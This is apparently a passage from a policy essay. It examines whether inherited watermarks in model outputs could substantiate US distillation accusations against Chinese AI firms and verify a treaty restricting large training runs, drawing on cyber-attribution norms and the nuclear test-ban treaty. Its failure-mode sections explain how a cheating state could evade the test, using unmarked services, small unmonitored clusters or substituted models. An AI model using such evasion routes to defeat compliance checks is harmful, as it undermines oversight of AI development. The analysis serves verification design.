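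This kind of evidence would add much less to the claim that Chinese progress depends on copying, because an inherited mark shows that a model learned from marked text but not how much better the model became. Remler and Hayum explain that to measure the benefit, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. They have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

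Removing bad examples from existing data and grading the student's answers, two training uses that CNAS describes, may also leave no text watermark. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude for both.

The allegation that Moonshot relayed customers' requests to Claude would be the easiest to check, because relayed answers would carry Claude's watermark at full strength. A neutral laboratory could buy answers from Moonshot and run the ordinary text detector on them. This would work only for answers that Claude wrote after watermarking began, and it would not show whether Moonshot also trained on them.

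Better evidence might not change American policy much. Remler and Hayum consider the existing evidence sufficient for action. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist called the Entity List, but that the administration delayed this to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had still not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation.

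CNAS wants the United States to press other countries to act against the resellers they host, but those governments may need more convincing because they can't inspect Anthropic's logs. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April would have the State Department publish a list of distillers. Companies on the list will want to know the evidence for including them.

### Lessons from accusations of cyberattacks

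States have faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts by states "should be substantiated". The group added that an attack may come from a state's territory or infrastructure without being attributable to that state. In 2021, a successor group advised governments to consider an incident's technical features, its scale and impact, the wider context and the results of consultations with the other state.

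These norms are not binding, set no standard of proof, and don't clearly require the accuser to publish its evidence. In 2016, the US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that international law does not require a state to reveal the evidence for an attribution before acting on it.

The norms fit distillation imperfectly because they concern wrongful acts by states. The United States mainly accuses companies, and the clearest violation is a breach of contract. Even conclusive proof that a Chinese model was trained on Claude's outputs would not show that anyone in the Chinese government knew about it.

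Evidence from a marked-text test is easier to disclose than much of the evidence about cyberattacks. A government that explains how it traced an intrusion may expose an informant or a surveillance method that it still needs. A provider can design its test for disclosure from the start, for instance by planning to retire the key, so American officials could publish strong evidence without revealing any intelligence.

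Chinese officials would still have good reason to distrust a test that an American company prepared with its own key and teacher model. The two governments could jointly appoint the examiner and use an audit like the one in the previous section. China could also run the same test on American models if it suspected that they had been trained on text from Chinese ones.

### An agreement that permits services but limits training

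Tests for marked text could also help states keep an agreement with each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs but keeps current AI applications available. Members would track AI chips and verify their use.

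Under such an agreement, a permitted service could generate training text for a forbidden model, and the amount of text alone would not reveal this. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day could produce 10 billion, enough for a large fine-tuning set, in less than 15 minutes. The text would look like ordinary answers to customers.

No published proposal seems to use inherited watermarks to detect this. As an illustration, an arrangement could work as follows:

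1. Each state declares its permitted services. A joint inspectorate creates a secret key for each service from random numbers that all the states contribute, so no state can choose the key. It replaces the key every few months.
2. The service marks everything its model writes, including reasoning traces and text for its own staff. Sealed hardware holds the key, receives the model's probabilities and returns the chosen token, so the operator never sees the key.
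3. Inspectors take random samples of the service's text and check them for the mark.
4. Before a state puts a new model into use, inspectors test it for the keys of all permitted services.
5. If a test is positive, the state has to open its training records to the inspectors.

The states could choose a watermark with a window of one token, the kind that student models inherit most easily. They could also require services to store their outputs and developers to provide their models' weights. Inspectors could then run open-weight, known-text tests, which need the least watermarked text.

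Stored outputs would be of limited help, however, because the inspectors wouldn't know which ones a developer had used. The 10 billion tokens in the example would be about one in 36,500 of the tokens the service produced in a year. Sander and colleagues still detected a mark when the student had trained on one in a thousand of the tested outputs, but nobody seems to have tried smaller fractions. The inspectors would need some other clue, such as a suspicious account or subject, to narrow the search.

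Routine testing would also require a strict threshold. If the inspectors tested 100 new models a year for ten keys on five subjects, they would run 5,000 tests. To keep the yearly risk of any false alarm below 5%, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.00001 for each test. The token test could reach that, but the gradient test would need 99,999 decoy keys for each service and subject.

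### Ways the arrangement could fail

A state that wanted to cheat could run an unmarked copy of a model on a small cluster of its own. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, so generating 10 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Eight Nvidia H100 chips running at a tenth of their rated speed would finish in about a month. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters with the capacity of more than 16 such chips, so this one would be too small to be monitored.

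Marking therefore can't replace other checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. They warn that much of the technology does not yet exist or has not been thoroughly tested. They focus on projects that use thousands of advanced chips, rather than on work that could be done on a single hidden server.

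The watermark key could make it easier to check that a service in a declared data centre ran the model it claimed to run. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) check this by repeating the computation with the same random numbers and comparing the tokens. With 300 tokens, they could reliably detect that a service had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Under a scheme like Gumbel-max, an inspectorate that held the key could recompute the random numbers itself. It would still need a trusted copy of the model, and it could check only text the service discloses.

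Marks may also be weakest in code and worked mathematics, where the inspectors most need them. The states could require a stronger mark, but this would make permitted services less accurate for honest customers. States that compete commercially would probably resist the requirement, or accept it only if every rival did the same.

Inspectors may not be able to get access to the new model, because states are likely to guard their military models most closely, and those are the models their rivals would most want tested. A test that needs only the model's text output would be less intrusive, because inspectors could query the model in the state's building without taking its weights away. But they would not be testing the right model if the state substituted a different one, and they could not test a model they didn't know existed.

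An honest developer's model could also test positive because its training data included marked text from the web. The states could require developers to remove such text before training. The inspectorate holds the keys, so it would run the detector for them. A positive result would then suggest that a developer had failed to filter its data, however the text got there. Filters would miss short or heavily edited passages, so the states would also have to agree how strong a mark to tolerate. No published measurements show where to set that limit.

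A positive result could be almost worthless if cheaters can easily evade the test and honest developers often train on marked text by accident. Suppose that 95% of cheating developers generate their text with services that don't mark it, and the test detects 45% of the others. If only 0.1% of honest models test positive, a positive result multiplies the odds that a developer cheated by about 23. If marked text on the web makes 10% of honest models test positive, and 10% of models from cheaters who avoided marked services, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.2.

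### How the nuclear test-ban treaty divides the work

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how states can share evidence without first agreeing on what it proves. It opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. Its monitoring network, planned to have 337 facilities, is designed to detect seismic waves, sound waves and radioactive material from nuclear explosions. A data centre in Vienna analyses the measurements and sends the results to member states. The treaty leaves each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

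Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a violation will be able to request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve the inspection. The state can support its request with data from the shared network, its own monitoring or both.

An inspectorate for marked text could divide the work in the same way. It could report how the real key ranked among decoy keys and how models not trained on the marked text scored, without declaring that anyone had cheated. Governments would combine this report with their own intelligence and vote on whether to demand the developer's training records.

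The comparison also shows two weaknesses in the watermark test. Scientists in any member state can reanalyse the seismic data, but they couldn't repeat the watermark test because the inspectorate can't give out a key that is still in use. Seismologists can also check their methods against decades of earthquakes and known explosions, whereas nobody has a similar collection of large commercial models whose full training history is known.

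It is also harder to hide a nuclear explosion from the monitoring network than to hide training on unmarked text from a watermark test. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, seismic stations recorded the explosion immediately. About two weeks later, a station in Canada detected radioactive xenon, which supported the conclusion that the explosion was nuclear. Account logs could provide similar independent support for a watermark test, but they would usually belong to a company from one of the countries in the dispute.

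### Inquiry, corroboration or proof

How much a positive result could support depends on the claim:

| Claim | Value of a positive result |
|---|---|
| A model's text depends on a particular secret key | Close to proof, if both sides control a well-designed test |
| A particular company copied from the provider | Corroboration for account records |
| A government ordered or knew about the copying | None without other evidence |
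| A state used a permitted service to train a new model | A ground for inquiry |

The appropriate threshold also depends on what a state would do in response. A state might accept a 1% false-positive rate if it would only make a confidential request for training records. It should demand much stronger evidence before imposing sanctions, including evidence of how the text reached the developer.

The method is currently more promising for the American accusations than for a treaty. Anthropic already claims to know which companies collected its text, when, and which abilities they wanted. If the next model from one of them carried Claude's mark on the same subjects, that would support the claims with evidence from outside Anthropic's logs. Treaty inspectors would often start without such leads, and a government that knew about the marks could avoid them by generating its training text elsewhere.
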